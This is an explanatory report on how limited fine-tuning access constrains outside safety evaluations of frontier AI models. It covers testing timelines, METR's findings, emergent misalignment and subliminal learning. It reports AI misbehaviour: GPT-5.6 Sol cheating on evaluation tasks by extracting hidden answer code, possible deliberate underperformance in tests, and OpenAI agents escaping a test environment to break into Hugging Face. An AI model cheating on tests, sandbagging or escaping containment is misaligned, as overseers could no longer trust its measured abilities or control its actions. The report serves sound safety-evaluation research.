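To illustrate how weak settings might add up, the audit started with Claude Opus 4.6's score of 80.8% on a software benchmark and reduced it to account for nine downgrades, such as removing reasoning, tools and the scaffold, which gave 9.9%. This result is only illustrative, because six of the nine effects are estimates, the other three come from comparisons that also involve a change of model, and the calculation assumes that all nine are independent.

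The audit did not rerun any experiments, so nobody knows how many conclusions would change with a better model. Some papers might have used tools without mentioning them, and the prompts that papers describe might have been bad. The full text was available for only about a quarter of the papers, and the search probably found about 60% of the relevant papers in the two topic areas where this was checked. The audit found no clear difference between papers with negative and positive conclusions in how far their models were behind the frontier. This counts against the suspicion that researchers get negative results mainly by testing especially outdated models.

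The audit did not measure why papers fall behind, though it mentions cost, access and publication delays. Restrictions on fine-tuning probably explain little of the gap, because anyone with an account and enough money could have prompted a newer model. The audit recorded eight settings, but not whether the researchers had trained the model. The figures therefore show that much of the literature falls short of what ordinary customers can do even without training a model.

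### What evaluators received before release

Institutes and specialist non-profits test much newer models, often before release, but they have very little time. miclchen's *Pre-Deployment Safety Testing Timelines for Frontier AI Models* collects published testing periods, many from *system cards*, the reports developers publish with new models. Claude did most of the research and miclchen spot-checked it, so individual entries may contain errors. Many evaluations have no published duration, so the listed periods may not be typical.

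| Model | Evaluator | Time with the model |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.5 (February 2025) | METR | 7 days |
| o3 and o4-mini (April 2025) | METR | 15 days according to OpenAI, three weeks according to METR |
| GPT-5 (August 2025) | METR | Three weeks |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 (September 2025) | AISI and Apollo Research | Less than a week |
| GPT-5.1-Codex-Max (November 2025) | METR | Two weeks |
| Claude Opus 4.5 (November 2025) | AISI | 8 days |
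| Claude Opus 4.6 (February 2026) | AISI | Three working days |
| GPT-5.5 (April 2026) | SecureBio | 8 days |

Under the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, at least 20 business days is appropriate for most evaluations. None of these testing periods was that long, although METR first had access to GPT-5 four weeks before its release. Apollo Research declined to give a formal assessment of Claude Opus 4.6 because it expected developing the experiments to take "a significant amount of time".

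Charnock and colleagues argue that evaluators with three weeks of access or less usually can't design new tests, build scaffolds for the model or repeat tests that went wrong, so elicitation can be shallow. Fine-tuning also takes time, even if the training run lasts only a few hours. The blue team in the auditing game, for example, misjudged some models partly because it ran out of time.

The number of days can also overstate how much useful time evaluators had. METR received an early version of GPT-5.1-Codex-Max on 4 November and a second version on 7 November. On 11 November, OpenAI told METR that the second version was final. The next day, it said that a bug might have affected this version and that METR should ideally rerun its tests. Most of the results in METR's report date from after this warning, and METR sent OpenAI a preliminary version only two days later.

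Money also limits evaluators. AISI has told developers and policymakers that "the most informative evaluations may be expensive", according to MLex's *AI cyber risks may be understated by lower-budget tests, UK institute warns* (2026). Some institutes get no access at all. The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026) reports that when Anthropic announced Mythos in April 2026 without releasing it to the public, AISI was the only government organisation outside the United States that could test its safety. AISI published its findings six days after the announcement. It also tests recent models from Google DeepMind, Anthropic and OpenAI before release, but under a voluntary system, according to eWeek's *UK Weighs Statutory AI Pre-Deployment Testing Amid Agent Security Incidents*.

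### What METR could and could not establish

METR's reports show what a well-connected evaluator can do without training access. METR could read GPT-5.1-Codex-Max's reasoning in some of the tests. It allowed the model 32 million tokens per attempt, its highest budget so far, and found that tokens beyond five million made only a modest difference. It also found seven faulty tasks by reviewing failed runs, and removing those tasks raised the model's time horizon from 2 hours 42 minutes to 3 hours 28 minutes.

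METR also asked OpenAI for written assurances. OpenAI said it had shared every elicitation technique it knew of that would drastically improve performance, and that it had not artificially suppressed the relevant abilities. METR assumed these statements were true without verifying them. It had used a similar checklist for GPT-5, and METR's *Progress Report June-August 2025* (2025) says the answers increased its confidence that the measured capabilities were not misleading. Such an assurance covers only techniques the developer already knows about. If OpenAI had not fine-tuned the model on tasks like METR's, it would not have known how much doing so could help.

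METR found no sign in 81 transcripts that the model was deliberately underperforming, but the model could probably tell that it was being tested, and METR wrote that it was "not as confident as we'd like to be" on this question. It still considered the model low-risk because of a large safety margin. METR did not expect catastrophic risks of the kinds it studied from a model with a time horizon below 20 hours, and the estimate was only 5 hours 15 minutes even after METR removed the faulty tasks and counted cheating as success. Better elicitation would have had to multiply the original estimate by more than seven to reach 20 hours.

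That margin had disappeared by the following summer. For its June 2026 evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol, METR (2026) received the final model, a "railfree" version (presumably one with fewer safeguards), the model's raw reasoning and a guide to OpenAI's Codex harness. METR does not list training access. In Charnock and colleagues' scheme, everything METR could do to the model counts as black-box access.

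The main problem was that Sol cheated more often than any other public model METR had tested with its standard scaffold. For example, it extracted hidden source code that contained the expected answer. METR estimated a time horizon of about 11 hours if it counted the cheating attempts as failures, 71 hours (confidence interval 13 to 11,400 hours) if it left them out, and over 270 hours if it counted them as successes. METR did not consider any of these figures a robust measurement.

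Cheating, like refusing, hides what a model can do, because a model that steals the answer may or may not have been able to work it out. Evaluators with training access could have tried to train the model not to cheat and then retested it, though this might have taught it to cheat less visibly instead. Without a reliable measurement, METR relied on OpenAI's benchmark scores and the long-term trend in AI progress to conclude that Sol was not far beyond other leading models. That conclusion may well be right, but much of the evidence came from OpenAI. OpenAI also had to approve the report before publication, as it had with METR's gpt-oss review, and METR again says this did not change its conclusions.

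Deeper access doesn't guarantee a good measurement. Anthropic can train and inspect its own models without restriction, but by early 2026 Claude Opus 4.6 had reached the ceiling on most of the company's tests of autonomous work. According to METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*, Anthropic relied mainly on a survey of 16 employees to find that Opus 4.6 could not easily replace the company's entry-level researchers.

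Developers do not seem to routinely let evaluators fine-tune their models. In May 2026, Apollo Research's *The Need for Deeper, White-Box Access to Maintain State of the Art* listed fine-tuning access as part of the minimum that evaluators need, along with raw reasoning and model versions with fewer safeguards. Apollo says it has worked with all the frontier developers on testing before release, so it presumably would not have had to ask for fine-tuning access if they usually provided it.

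### When a test can put a ceiling on risk

A measured score is a lower bound on what a model can do, but anyone who wants to show that a model is safe needs an upper bound. *When does capability elicitation bound risk?*, from the AI safety non-profit Redwood Research, explains what would have to be true for a test to provide one. Its argument starts with a *red team*, a group of testers who act as attackers and try to get the model to do something dangerous. If the red team is at least as dangerous as the people it stands in for, and it fails, those people should fail too.

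This argument depends on several premises:

1. **The red team must be at least as capable as the real attackers.** Redwood Research compares labour and skill. A red team of 100 full-time contractors probably has more people than all the likely lone terrorists combined, and more skill per person. The contractors can also read any new technique that such attackers could find in published research. They are no match for everyone in the world who works on machine learning.
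2. **The red team must be able to do whatever the attackers can do to the model.** The comparison of labour and skill takes this for granted, but outside evaluators often can't. A hundred experts who can only prompt a model can't stand in for one competent thief who has stolen the weights and can fine-tune them.
3. **The deployment must stay fixed.** The result holds for a particular model with particular tools, safeguards and known techniques. If any of these change, the developer has to test again.
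4. **The test tasks must resemble the real danger.** Nobody can test an actual attack, so evaluators use practice tasks and extrapolate from the results.

The third premise is reasonable for a closed-weight model on secure servers, because the developer can repeat the tests as techniques improve and restrict the model if the results become worrying. It fails for an open-weight model, because a better training method published two years later will work on every copy. It can also fail for a closed-weight model when the developer changes what customers may do. For example, a prompt-only test of Gemini 3.8 Flash in September 2026 would not have covered the fine-tuning that Google opened to customers in November.

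Redwood Research also mentions forecasting as a way to deal with change. In its November 2025 report, METR forecast that, barring a breakthrough, OpenAI's models would have a time horizon of at most 13 hours 25 minutes by April 2026. How well that forecast held up is hard to judge, because the 2026 estimates for GPT-5.6 Sol range from 11 to over 270 hours.

The argument so far concerns human attackers. Redwood Research treats the possibility that the model itself does worse in tests than in real use as a separate problem. A red team's skill does not solve it, because the testers might never see the model's best work. Fine-tuning the model on the dangerous task can help under three conditions:

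- A model that underperforms on the test tasks must also underperform on the training tasks. Suppose a developer has ten dangerous tasks, trains on five and tests on the other five. If the model holds back on only one task, there is a 50% chance that this task is in the test half, where training never touches the problem directly.
- The training must penalise poor performance. Human demonstrations may not do so if the model's best strategy is unlike a human's. On one set of AI research tasks, AI agents checked their score about eight times as often as people did, so training them to work like people might have made them worse.
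- The training must actually remove the underperformance. A few expensive demonstrations may not be enough, and some abilities may be hard to train at all, such as learning on the job over a month.

Redwood Research considered it enough to prompt a version without refusals, because it did not think that models at the time could selectively underperform on particular tasks. That is harder to assume now that METR has reported that GPT-5.6 Sol showed substantial awareness of its situation and reasoned about the test environment. Sol has some of the abilities it would need to underperform selectively, though METR's report doesn't show that it did so.

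### When fine-tuning overstates the risk

A fine-tuned score can also overstate what customers can do with a model they can't fine-tune. In the invented example, the trained model solved 55% of the tasks, but customers who can't train it would solve only around 38% unless they found a better prompt. A developer that used the 55% score to judge the risk from ordinary customers might delay a useful product or add safeguards that interfere with legitimate work. This is a realistic concern for GPT-6 Astra, which ordinary customers can't fine-tune.

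Training can also teach the model a skill that its users would not have. If evaluators train a model on 5,000 expert examples of a dangerous procedure and it then performs well, much of the skill may have come from the examples. An attacker with the same weights but no experts might get no useful help from it. The near-perfect tic-tac-toe scores in the auditing game came from this kind of teaching.

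Even an accurate test score can exaggerate the practical danger. METR has found that AI agents do better on software benchmarks than in messier real-world settings, and mentions agents that solve hour-long programming problems but make disastrous mistakes when stocking a vending machine. Evaluators can also inflate a score by combining results. To check how high its tests could measure, METR took the best result any model had achieved on each task and calculated a time horizon for the combined results. It was about 10 hours, compared with 2 hours 42 minutes for GPT-5.1-Codex-Max at the time. METR says nobody could build an agent anywhere near that level if it had only one attempt per task.

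Fine-tuning can be worthwhile for evaluators even when the public can only prompt the model. Millions of users will try far more prompts than any evaluator can, and some may find one that works much better. The fine-tuned model's score gives a rough estimate of how well such a prompt could work. This estimate can be too low, because a badly chosen training set can leave a model performing worse than it would with a good prompt.

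The right measurement therefore depends on who might cause harm and what they can do to the model:

| Source of the risk | What they can do | Most suitable measurement |
|---|---|---|
| Customers who can only prompt the model | Try many prompts, tools and attempts, and try to get around refusals | The best score with prompts and tools on a version without refusals, plus a separate test of the safeguards |
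| Customers of a fine-tuning service | Train in the ways the service allows, on data that pass its filters | The best score after training through the same service |
| Thieves with a copy of the weights, or users of an open-weight model | Train without restriction, remove refusals and keep the copy | The best score after unrestricted training, with a margin for future techniques |
| The model itself, if it might perform worse in tests than in use | Hold back on some tasks | The best score after training on similar tasks, along with a check of its reasoning |

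Outside evaluators with black-box access can make the first of these measurements if the developer gives them a version without refusals, but they can't make the others. The third also matters for closed-weight models, because a model that is safe enough to sell through a website may not be safe if someone steals it. An evaluator who has only prompted the model can say something about how safe it is to sell that way, but very little about how safe it would be if stolen.

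## How does limited training access change what outsiders learn about safety?

An evaluator who can only send prompts to a model can't answer safety questions about what training does to it. These include whether training on one narrow task changes the model's behaviour on unrelated ones, and whether a model that an institute has judged safe will still refuse dangerous requests after a hospital adapts it. Researchers outside OpenAI discovered two surprising effects of this kind, *emergent misalignment* and *subliminal learning*, in experiments that included training OpenAI's models through its public service. Much of the follow-up work uses open-weight models, and the results vary so much between models that they are a poor guide to how any particular closed model would react.

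### Emergent misalignment in GPT-4o

In 2025, Betley and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o to write code with security flaws, then asked it questions unrelated to programming. Some of its answers were violent, and some included the claim that AI should enslave humanity. The training data contained nothing like this. The researchers called the effect emergent misalignment. A model is *misaligned* when its behaviour conflicts with what its developers and users want.

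*Nature* published a version of the study in January 2026. According to a Japanese press summary from Nature Asia, the fine-tuned model wrote insecure code more than 80% of the time. It also gave misaligned answers to unrelated questions about 20% of the time, while the original GPT-4o never did. An evaluator who had only prompted the original would not have seen this behavior.

The 20% figure probably overstates how common the behaviour was. *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (Schreiber and Goldstein, 2026) points out that the figure comes from eight questions that Betley and colleagues selected afterwards because the answers were interesting. On 48 questions chosen in advance, the rate was 6%.

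The main control was a copy of GPT-4o trained on secure code. It did not become misaligned, so training on code was not enough to cause the effect. Another control was trained on insecure code that the user had requested for a computer security class. It did not become misaligned either, which suggests that the effect depended on the code's apparent purpose as well as its flaws.

Schreiber and Goldstein repeated the experiment on GPT-4o with a larger test. They wrote 240 unfinished sentences on subjects such as deception and power-seeking, had the model complete each one three times, and used Claude Haiku 4.5 to score the completions from 0 to 10. One sentence began "If someone betrayed me after I trusted them, I would". After training on secure code, DeepSeek-V3.1, one of the open-weight models they also tested, completed it with ending the friendship, and after training on insecure code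 it described a murder. The researchers measured emergent misalignment as the difference between these two versions of a model, to exclude damage that any coding data might cause.

The effect appeared again in GPT-4o on all six benchmarks. Misalignment rose by 23.1 percentage points on the deception benchmark and by 13.4 points on the unfinished sentences. The scores are somewhat subjective, since Claude Haiku 4.5 and GPT-4.1 mini agreed only moderately on a sample of 100 completions.

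### The same training in open-weight models

Schreiber and Goldstein gave each of 12 open-weight models the same training twice, and only two became misaligned both times. The table shows how many points lower each model scored after training on insecure code than after training on secure code. For GPT-4o, the difference was 2.38 points.

| Model | Weights | First run | Second run |
|---|---|---|---|
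| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 671 billion | 3.06 | 4.42 |
| Qwen3-235B | 235 billion | 1.02 | 1.21 |
| DeepSeek-V3.1-Base | 671 billion | 1.34 (not significant) | 2.29 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 70 billion | 0.99 (not significant) | 2.06 |
| Qwen3-30B-Base | 30 billion | 0.34 (not significant) | 1.00 |
| Seven others | 4 to 120 billion | No consistent effect | No consistent effect |

Across the 12 models and GPT-4o, larger models tended to change more, and size accounted for about 45% of the variation. But this pattern depends heavily on a few very large models, and GPT-4o's size of 200 billion weights is an outside estimate.

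Size can't be the whole explanation, because Betley and colleagues also found the effect in Qwen2.5-Coder-32B-Instruct, which has only 32 billion weights, according to Nature Asia. The training data matter too. When Schreiber and Goldstein trained on reckless medical advice instead of insecure code, all 12 models they tested became misaligned on the unfinished sentences. This is less surprising than the result with code, because many of the sentences were about harm and safety, a subject close to what the models learned from the medical data. *Do Emergent Misalignment Models Share a Circuit?* (2026) studies versions of a Qwen model with just three billion weights, including one trained on harmful medical advice.

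*Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical* (2026) offers an explanation for some of this variation. It measures how close a test prompt is to the training data in the original model's internal representation, and finds that closer prompts get worse answers after training. Across 12 combinations of model and dataset, the average correlation between distance and misbehaviour was −0.73, which is strong enough to help predict which prompts will cause trouble. But measuring this distance requires access to the model's internals, so outsiders couldn't do it for GPT-4o.

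Researchers disagree about whether misaligned models have something in common internally. *Do Emergent Misalignment Models Share a Circuit?* cites earlier work that found similar patterns of activations in separately trained models. *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical* found no pattern that carried over from one misaligned model to another. If the second paper is right, a detector built for one fine-tuned model may not work on another.

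Open weights also let Schreiber and Goldstein find a way to avoid the problem. They saved copies of each model during training and found that the coding skill usually appeared before the misalignment. Stopping training in time avoided the misalignment and kept an average of 93% of the skill. This worked much less well with the medical data, where the misalignment appeared so early that avoiding it meant losing more than 10% of the skill.

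The researchers could not try this on GPT-4o because OpenAI's service did not provide the intermediate copies they needed. They instead used a much lower learning rate, which removed 76.5% of the misalignment and kept 97.7% of the skill. They think a longer search for good settings might remove the remaining misalignment. Only the service's remaining customers could run that search, and they have until January to do it.

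### Subliminal learning

Subliminal learning occurs when a model picks up a trait from another model's output even though the output seems to have nothing to do with that trait. Cloud and colleagues described it in 2025 and published a version in *Nature* in 2026. Their experiment has four steps:

1. The researchers give a teacher model a trait, such as a love of owls, through an instruction or fine-tuning.
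2. The teacher writes data on an unrelated subject, such as sequences of numbers.
3. The researchers filter out anything that refers to the trait.
4. They fine-tune a student on the remaining data and ask it neutral questions, such as what its favourite animal is.

In Cloud and colleagues' experiments, students trained on numbers from a teacher model came to share its favourite animal, and even its misalignment. For comparison, a control student trained on numbers from a teacher without the trait. The effect also appeared when the data were code or written-out reasoning.

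van der Weijden, Brack and Báez Santamaría (2026), in *Reproducing and Evaluating the Generalizability of Subliminal Learning in Open-Weight Models*, confirmed the main finding and obtained some remarkable numbers. A Qwen model with seven billion weights named Donald Trump as its favourite politician in about 0.06% of answers after the control training. After training on 10,000 number sequences from a teacher with that preference, it named him in about 78%. The effect was weaker in Google's Gemma 3 and almost absent in Ministral, a French model of about the same size as the Qwen one. Some traits even went the wrong way, and training on numbers from an elephant-loving teacher made Qwen less likely to name elephants.

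These results are a problem for anyone who hopes to find unwanted traits by inspecting the training data. Van der Weijden and colleagues trained a simple classifier to tell the teacher's numbers from the control numbers, and it did barely better than chance. A better classifier might succeed, but for now it is more reliable to train a student on the data and check whether it picks up the traits.

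Cloud and colleagues found that the effect depended on the teacher and student having the same base model, and they explained this mathematically. If two models start with the same weights, then under certain conditions, training the student on the teacher's output moves the student's weights in the teacher's direction, whatever the output is about. *Subliminal Learning is Non-Semantic Distillation* (2026) also argues that the teacher and student must start with the same weights. It argues that a bias affects the numbers in an essentially arbitrary way, so only a student with nearly the same internal structure can pick it up.

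Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026), in *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, show that "must" is too strong. They used versions of a small open model, Pythia, whose creators had varied the starting weights and the order of the training data separately. Tang and colleagues counted how often a student's preference for the teacher's animal was stronger than that of every control student:

| Relationship between teacher and student | Share of runs | Median gain in those runs |
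|---|---|---|
| Same model | 97% | 35.3 points |
| Same starting weights, different data order | 47% | 6.0 points |
| Different starting weights, same data order | 16% | 1.9 points |
| Both different | 19% | 0.8 points |

When the starting weights and data order both differed, 5,010 runs still beat every control, while chance would rarely have produced more than 586. So the trait can pass between separately trained models, but the typical gain in those runs was less than a fortieth of the gain between identical models. The difference was smaller in OLMo, another family of open models, where the median gain was 9.6 points for identical models and 2.5 points for models with different starting weights and training data.

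Tang and colleagues also found a partial explanation that doesn't require matching internal structure. When they replaced the teacher's sequences with random numbers that had the same overall frequencies, 40% to 92% of the effect remained in Pythia, but only 5% to 36% in OLMo. In earlier experiments on models trained to follow instructions, scrambling the numbers had largely destroyed the effect.

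This work matters for closed models because developers also train new models on the output of older ones. Outsiders usually don't know which of a developer's models share starting weights or which ones generated training data for others. They can't repeat the experiment on models they aren't allowed to train, so they depend on the developer to check.

### Safety after ordinary domain training

Fine-tuning on ordinary data can also weaken a model's safety behaviour. *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency* (2025) reviews earlier work in which 340 harmful examples removed GPT-4's safeguards and innocuous general-purpose data partly removed those of other models. Data in lists, bullet points and mathematical formats seemed to do the most damage. An early study summarised by Stanford HAI used OpenAI's fine-tuning service to test harmful and harmless data on GPT-3.5 Turbo.

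One possible reason is that the first few words of a model's answer mostly determine whether it refuses. Training a model on thousands of medical questions that all receive a direct answer makes it more likely to start with a direct answer, even when it should refuse.

The damage can be small, however. In *Trustworthiness Costs of Domain Adaptation in Small Language Models*, Paramkusham (2026) fine-tuned three models with 1 to 2.6 billion weights on medical, legal and financial data, then tested them on 200 harmful requests and on TruthfulQA, a set of questions designed to elicit common falsehoods. Among the safety-trained models, the share of harmful requests they failed to refuse rose by an average of 3.3 percentage points. The largest rise was 10.3 points, for Gemma 2 after medical training. Gemma's TruthfulQA score fell by about six points after medical or financial training, while Llama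 3.2's rose by about two after legal or financial training.

Paramkusham also followed the common advice to protect models by mixing examples from a safety dataset into the training data. This instead added an average of 9.6 points to the share of harmful requests that the safety-trained models did not refuse. The examples were answers that people had preferred in conversations with an AI assistant. Many of these may not have been refusals, so a dataset with more refusals might have worked better.

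Other teams' medical models show similarly mixed results. *Benchmarking the Safety of Large Language Models for Robotic Health Attendant Control* (2026) compared medical models with general ones as controllers for care robots. UltraMedical was consistently safer than its general counterpart, while Meditron3, OpenBioLLM and Aloe were less safe than theirs. Medical training can evidently preserve or even improve safety, but a hospital can't assume that it did so for a particular model.

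Testing the adapted model's safety once may not be enough. Paramkusham cites work by Fraser and colleagues in which seemingly trivial changes to the fine-tuning setup led to substantially different safety results. A hospital that retrains its model each year on new reports would have to repeat the tests each time.

Developers may not always do this testing. In April 2025, Fortune (2025) reported that Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, had criticised OpenAI's revised Preparedness Framework for no longer requiring safety tests of fine-tuned models, though the company may still run them. Whether OpenAI tests fine-tuned models still matters after its fine-tuning service closes, because it sells specialised models of its own, such as GPT-6 Astra Law. A customer can compare Astra's refusals with Astra Law's, but can't train a control version to find out whether the legal data caused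 any difference.

### What researchers lose when a model is retired

Once a company retires a closed model, most outsiders can no longer check or extend experiments on it. Schreiber and Goldstein used the August 2024 version of GPT-4o. *Self-Modeling Interventions can Modulate Emergent Misalignment* (2026) used the April 2025 version of GPT-4.1 because it was the largest frontier model that outsiders could fine-tune through OpenAI's public service. OpenAI will shut down both models in January, along with every copy that researchers have trained.

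van der Weijden and colleagues wanted to reproduce work that had mainly used GPT-4.1. They write that they were "limited to open-weight models" because OpenAI's fine-tuning of its GPT-4.x models was no longer available. That was true for newcomers, though not for the service's remaining customers. The researchers acknowledge that they can't compare their results with the originals model for model. If an effect is weaker in Gemma than it was in GPT-4.1, the original finding may have been fragile, or the models may simply differ. Rerunning the GPT-4.1 experiment would be the obvious way to find out.

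Saved transcripts and datasets solve part of this problem. Researchers can rescore old answers with a better judge, or use the same training data on another model. But they can't ask a deleted model a new question, or find out whether a mistake in training affected the result.

Two mistakes in Paramkusham's study show why this matters. The program that counted refusals did not recognise curly apostrophes, so it missed refusals containing words like "can’t". This made Llama 3.2 appear several times more harmful than it was, and its safety seemed to collapse. An early version of the paper also combined two adapters incorrectly. Paramkusham could correct the count from saved answers, but correcting the adapters required building and testing new models, which was possible because the base models were open. If someone in February finds a similar mistake in an experiment on GPT-4o, hardly anyone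 outside OpenAI will be able to correct it.

### Open-weight models as stand-ins

Open-weight models are the main alternative, and for some purposes they are better, but it is hard to draw conclusions from them about a closed model. Suppose a team trains Kimi K3 on a company's sales calls and finds that it becomes more deceptive. To conclude that GPT-6 Astra would react the same way, the team has to assume that:

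1. The change in Kimi K3 is real and would appear again with new training runs and a different judge.
2. The change doesn't depend on size, starting weights, pre-training data or anything else that differs between the two models.
3. OpenAI's post-training and safeguards would not prevent the change.
4. Whoever trained Astra would use similar data, a similar method and a similar amount of training.

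The team can check whether the change in Kimi K3 is real by repeating the experiment. Three of the models in Schreiber and Goldstein's study became misaligned in only one of two runs, so a single run would not be enough.

The assumption that the differences between the models don't matter is much harder to defend. Ministral and Qwen are about the same size, but one hardly responded to subliminal learning and the other responded dramatically. Pythia and OLMo differed in how much the teacher's number frequencies mattered. With insecure code, only 2 of the 12 open-weight models showed consistent misalignment. A team that had picked three of the 12 at random would have had a 55% chance of missing both. A team with little money would probably have picked small models, which would have increased that risk.

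Limited training access might matter less as open-weight models catch up with closed ones. Epoch AI estimated in May 2026 that the best open-weight models had lagged the closed frontier by an average of four months since January. The gap on its capabilities index averaged 8 points, about the same as between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. The lag varies by skill, and Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* includes an October estimate of six to seven months for cybersecurity.

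By this measure, open models are closer to the frontier than the closed models that OpenAI's customers could still train. GPT-4.1 scores 137.6 on the index, the open-weight Kimi K2.6 scores 151.6 and GPT-5.5 scores 158.2. Outsiders would probably learn more about what frontier models can do after training by studying Kimi K2.6 than by studying GPT-4.1.

But two models with similar scores may have been trained on different documents, with different teacher models, and to refuse different requests. Training on insecure code made OpenAI's GPT-4o misaligned but had no consistent effect on its open-weight gpt-oss-120b, which scores 140.8 on the index, well above the 129.4 of a late version of GPT-4o. Anyone who had tested only gpt-oss-120b, choosing it as a stand-in because of its capability, would have wrongly concluded that GPT-4o was safe to train on such code.

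Schreiber and Goldstein found that models with higher initial alignment scores tended to show larger drops in those scores after training on insecure code, even after controlling for model size. They caution that the higher-scoring models may just be more sensitive to any fine-tuning. Still, better safety training does not necessarily make a closed model more resistant to harmful fine-tuning. However, a closed service's filters might block harmful outputs even if the weights had changed, so an experiment on open weights without those filters could overstate the danger to ordinary customers.

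Training settings can also change the result. A lower learning rate removed most of the misalignment in GPT-4o, so two teams with the same data but different learning rates could reach opposite conclusions. *Self-Modeling Interventions can Modulate Emergent Misalignment* used the settings OpenAI's service selected automatically for GPT-4.1, but its own settings for two open models with 32 and 36 billion weights. Researchers who want to predict how OpenAI's own training would affect Astra don't even know the method or the data.

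Open-weight experiments are therefore good for showing that an effect is possible and working out how it happens. They can't establish how strong it would be in Astra, and failing to find it in an open model is weak evidence that Astra wouldn't have the same effect. An effect that appears in many unrelated models, as misalignment did after fine-tuning on reckless medical advice, gives more reason to expect it in a closed one.

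The best way to find out how well open models predict closed ones is to give both the same training. *Self-Modeling Interventions can Modulate Emergent Misalignment* could include GPT-4.1 in such a comparison in June 2026. After January, ordinary customers could still repeat the medical or legal training on Gemini 3.8 Flash, but it is unclear whether Google would accept thousands of examples of deliberately insecure code.

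## Which arrangements would give outsiders enough access, and at what risk?

Commercial fine-tuning services already let outsiders train some closed-weight models without receiving the weights. A similar service for vetted evaluators, with access to the newest models and no filter on training data, would let them measure much of what outsiders currently can't. The risks seem manageable. Since September 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic have mostly chosen instead to bring a few evaluators inside their companies.

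### Ways to give access without giving up the weights

*Structured access* lets outsiders examine or train a model through an interface the developer controls. Commercial fine-tuning is one example, but its filters would block the data evaluators need to test for dangerous abilities. Charnock and colleagues therefore specify unfiltered fine-tuning in their access scheme. University groups could use such an interface from their own offices.

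The developer could also run the training job for an outsider, who would supply the data and a grader and get back the results. OpenAI did part of this when it added training data for gpt-oss at METR's request. The developer's engineers can use better methods than an interface might offer. But the outsider has to trust them to train the model well and report everything, and the developer sees the outsider's tasks.

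A *secure enclave* is protected hardware that runs a program without letting the machine's owner read its contents. The developer puts in the model, the evaluator puts in the test, and only the agreed results come out. According to *Frontier AI Auditing*, Anthropic and AISI have tried this on Nvidia H100s with software from OpenMined, but only with small systems not in commercial use. Training a trillion-weight model in an enclave would be much harder, because even LoRA needs about 25 accelerators to hold the weights.

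Evaluators can also visit the developer and work on its machines. In July 2026, OpenAI agents escaped a test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts open-weight models. Afterwards OpenAI let three researchers investigate at its offices for six days. Goyal, Cen and Ho (2026), in *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?*, note that the researchers had to keep to seven agreed questions and couldn't query the main model involved. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) adds that they had too much material to read themselves in the time available and left much of the analysis to AI agents. One of the researchers, Ryan Greenblatt, who led the password-lock experiments, wrote that the agents' analysis was often wrong or missing key details.

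Embedded evaluators stay for months instead of days. Government institutes negotiate their own agreements. OpenAI and Anthropic have given AISI and its American counterpart, CAISI, several versions of their safety filters, along with the filters' scores and known weaknesses.

The table includes some inferences about costs and leaks, because few of these arrangements have yet been used for training.

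| Arrangement | Who could use it | Who would pay | What could leak |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training through an interface | Vetted universities, non-profits and institutes | The user, by the token, or the developer through free credits | Harmful training data and ways to remove safeguards |
| Training job run by the developer | Anyone whose proposal the developer accepts | Mostly the developer | The evaluator's private tasks, to the developer |
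| Secure enclave | Teams with specialist engineers | Probably both sides | Very little, if the enclave works |
| Visits to the developer | Small teams, for days or weeks | The evaluator's funders, with the developer providing space and supervision | Trade secrets that visitors see and remember |
| Embedded evaluators | A few organisations that the developer selects | The developer, or the evaluator's own donors | Code, research plans and details of unreleased models |
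| Agreement with a government institute | The institute's staff | Taxpayers | Trade secrets and dangerous findings |

### Security concerns and safeguards

Evaluators who fine-tune away a model's refusals use datasets and methods that would also help an attacker. Charnock and colleagues warn that these could leak, or that a malicious evaluator could use the unrestricted model for a cyberattack. Token probabilities can reveal details of the model's size and architecture. Access to activations and gradients is riskier, because it might help someone reconstruct parts of the weights. Evaluators who work with several companies could also unintentionally pass know-how from one to another.

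Most of the proposed safeguards come from other industries. The developer can keep the weights on its own servers, log every action, issue accounts that expire, and limit each evaluator's access to what the job requires. It can also screen evaluators and have them sign nondisclosure agreements. *Frontier AI Auditing* suggests borrowing "clean teams" from company mergers. Members of these teams may see confidential information but take no part in decisions where it would create a conflict of interest.

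Supervising evaluators also takes up the developer's staff time. Charnock and colleagues recommend standard terms and a single contact person to reduce this burden, and they conclude that existing safeguards can probably handle the remaining risks of fine-tuning access. The comparison with other industries is only partly reassuring, because a method for getting weapons advice out of a model can't be taken back once it leaks, and it could lead to deaths rather than the large financial losses a company can suffer when its accounts leak.

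Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews* reports that two further safeguards came up in talks with evaluators. Developers' employees might watch embedded teams at work, and evaluators embedded at one company might be barred from working at its rivals. Both could limit what evaluators learn, because employees may speak less freely in front of a colleague, and a ban on working at rivals would make scarce evaluators even harder to find. Business Standard's *What is METR, the US-based nonprofit evaluating frontier AI systems?* reports that METR has struggled to hire enough researchers.

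Evaluators also need to keep their private test tasks secret from developers. A developer that sees the tasks might train its next model on them, even by accident, and later scores would then mean little. *Frontier AI Auditing* therefore recommends test environments in which the developer can't watch or influence the tests.

### Three levels of access and the EU Code

The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI requires signatories to give external evaluators "appropriate" access but does not define the term. Charnock and colleagues propose three access levels, each including everything in the one before.

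| Level | Access to the model | Information | Time | Matching term in the Code |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AL1 | Inputs and outputs, raw reasoning, versions without refusals, safety filters switched on or off | System prompt, topics in the training data, list of safeguards | At least 20 business days | "Best practice" |
| AL2 | Unfiltered fine-tuning, token probabilities, control over how the model picks tokens | Detailed evaluation methods | At least 20 business days | "The state of the art" |
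| AL3 | All activations and gradients, fine-tuning with a custom loss function | Breakdown of the training data, full internal test reports | More than 20 business days | "More innovative" |

The levels correspond to black-box, grey-box and white-box access, so fine-tuning first becomes available at AL2. Charnock and colleagues think AL1 is the minimum the Code requires. They suggest AL2 for models with a significant jump in capabilities, and consider it clearly feasible for developers. In January 2026 they knew of no outside evaluator who had tried white-box access on a closed-weight model.

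They matched the levels to the Code themselves, and they acknowledge that the Code's wording is open to interpretation. They cite OpenAI's earlier fine-tuning on custom data as evidence that AL2 is the state of the art. This is a weak precedent, because OpenAI's public service screened the data and is now closing.

Several parts of the Code bear on elicitation:

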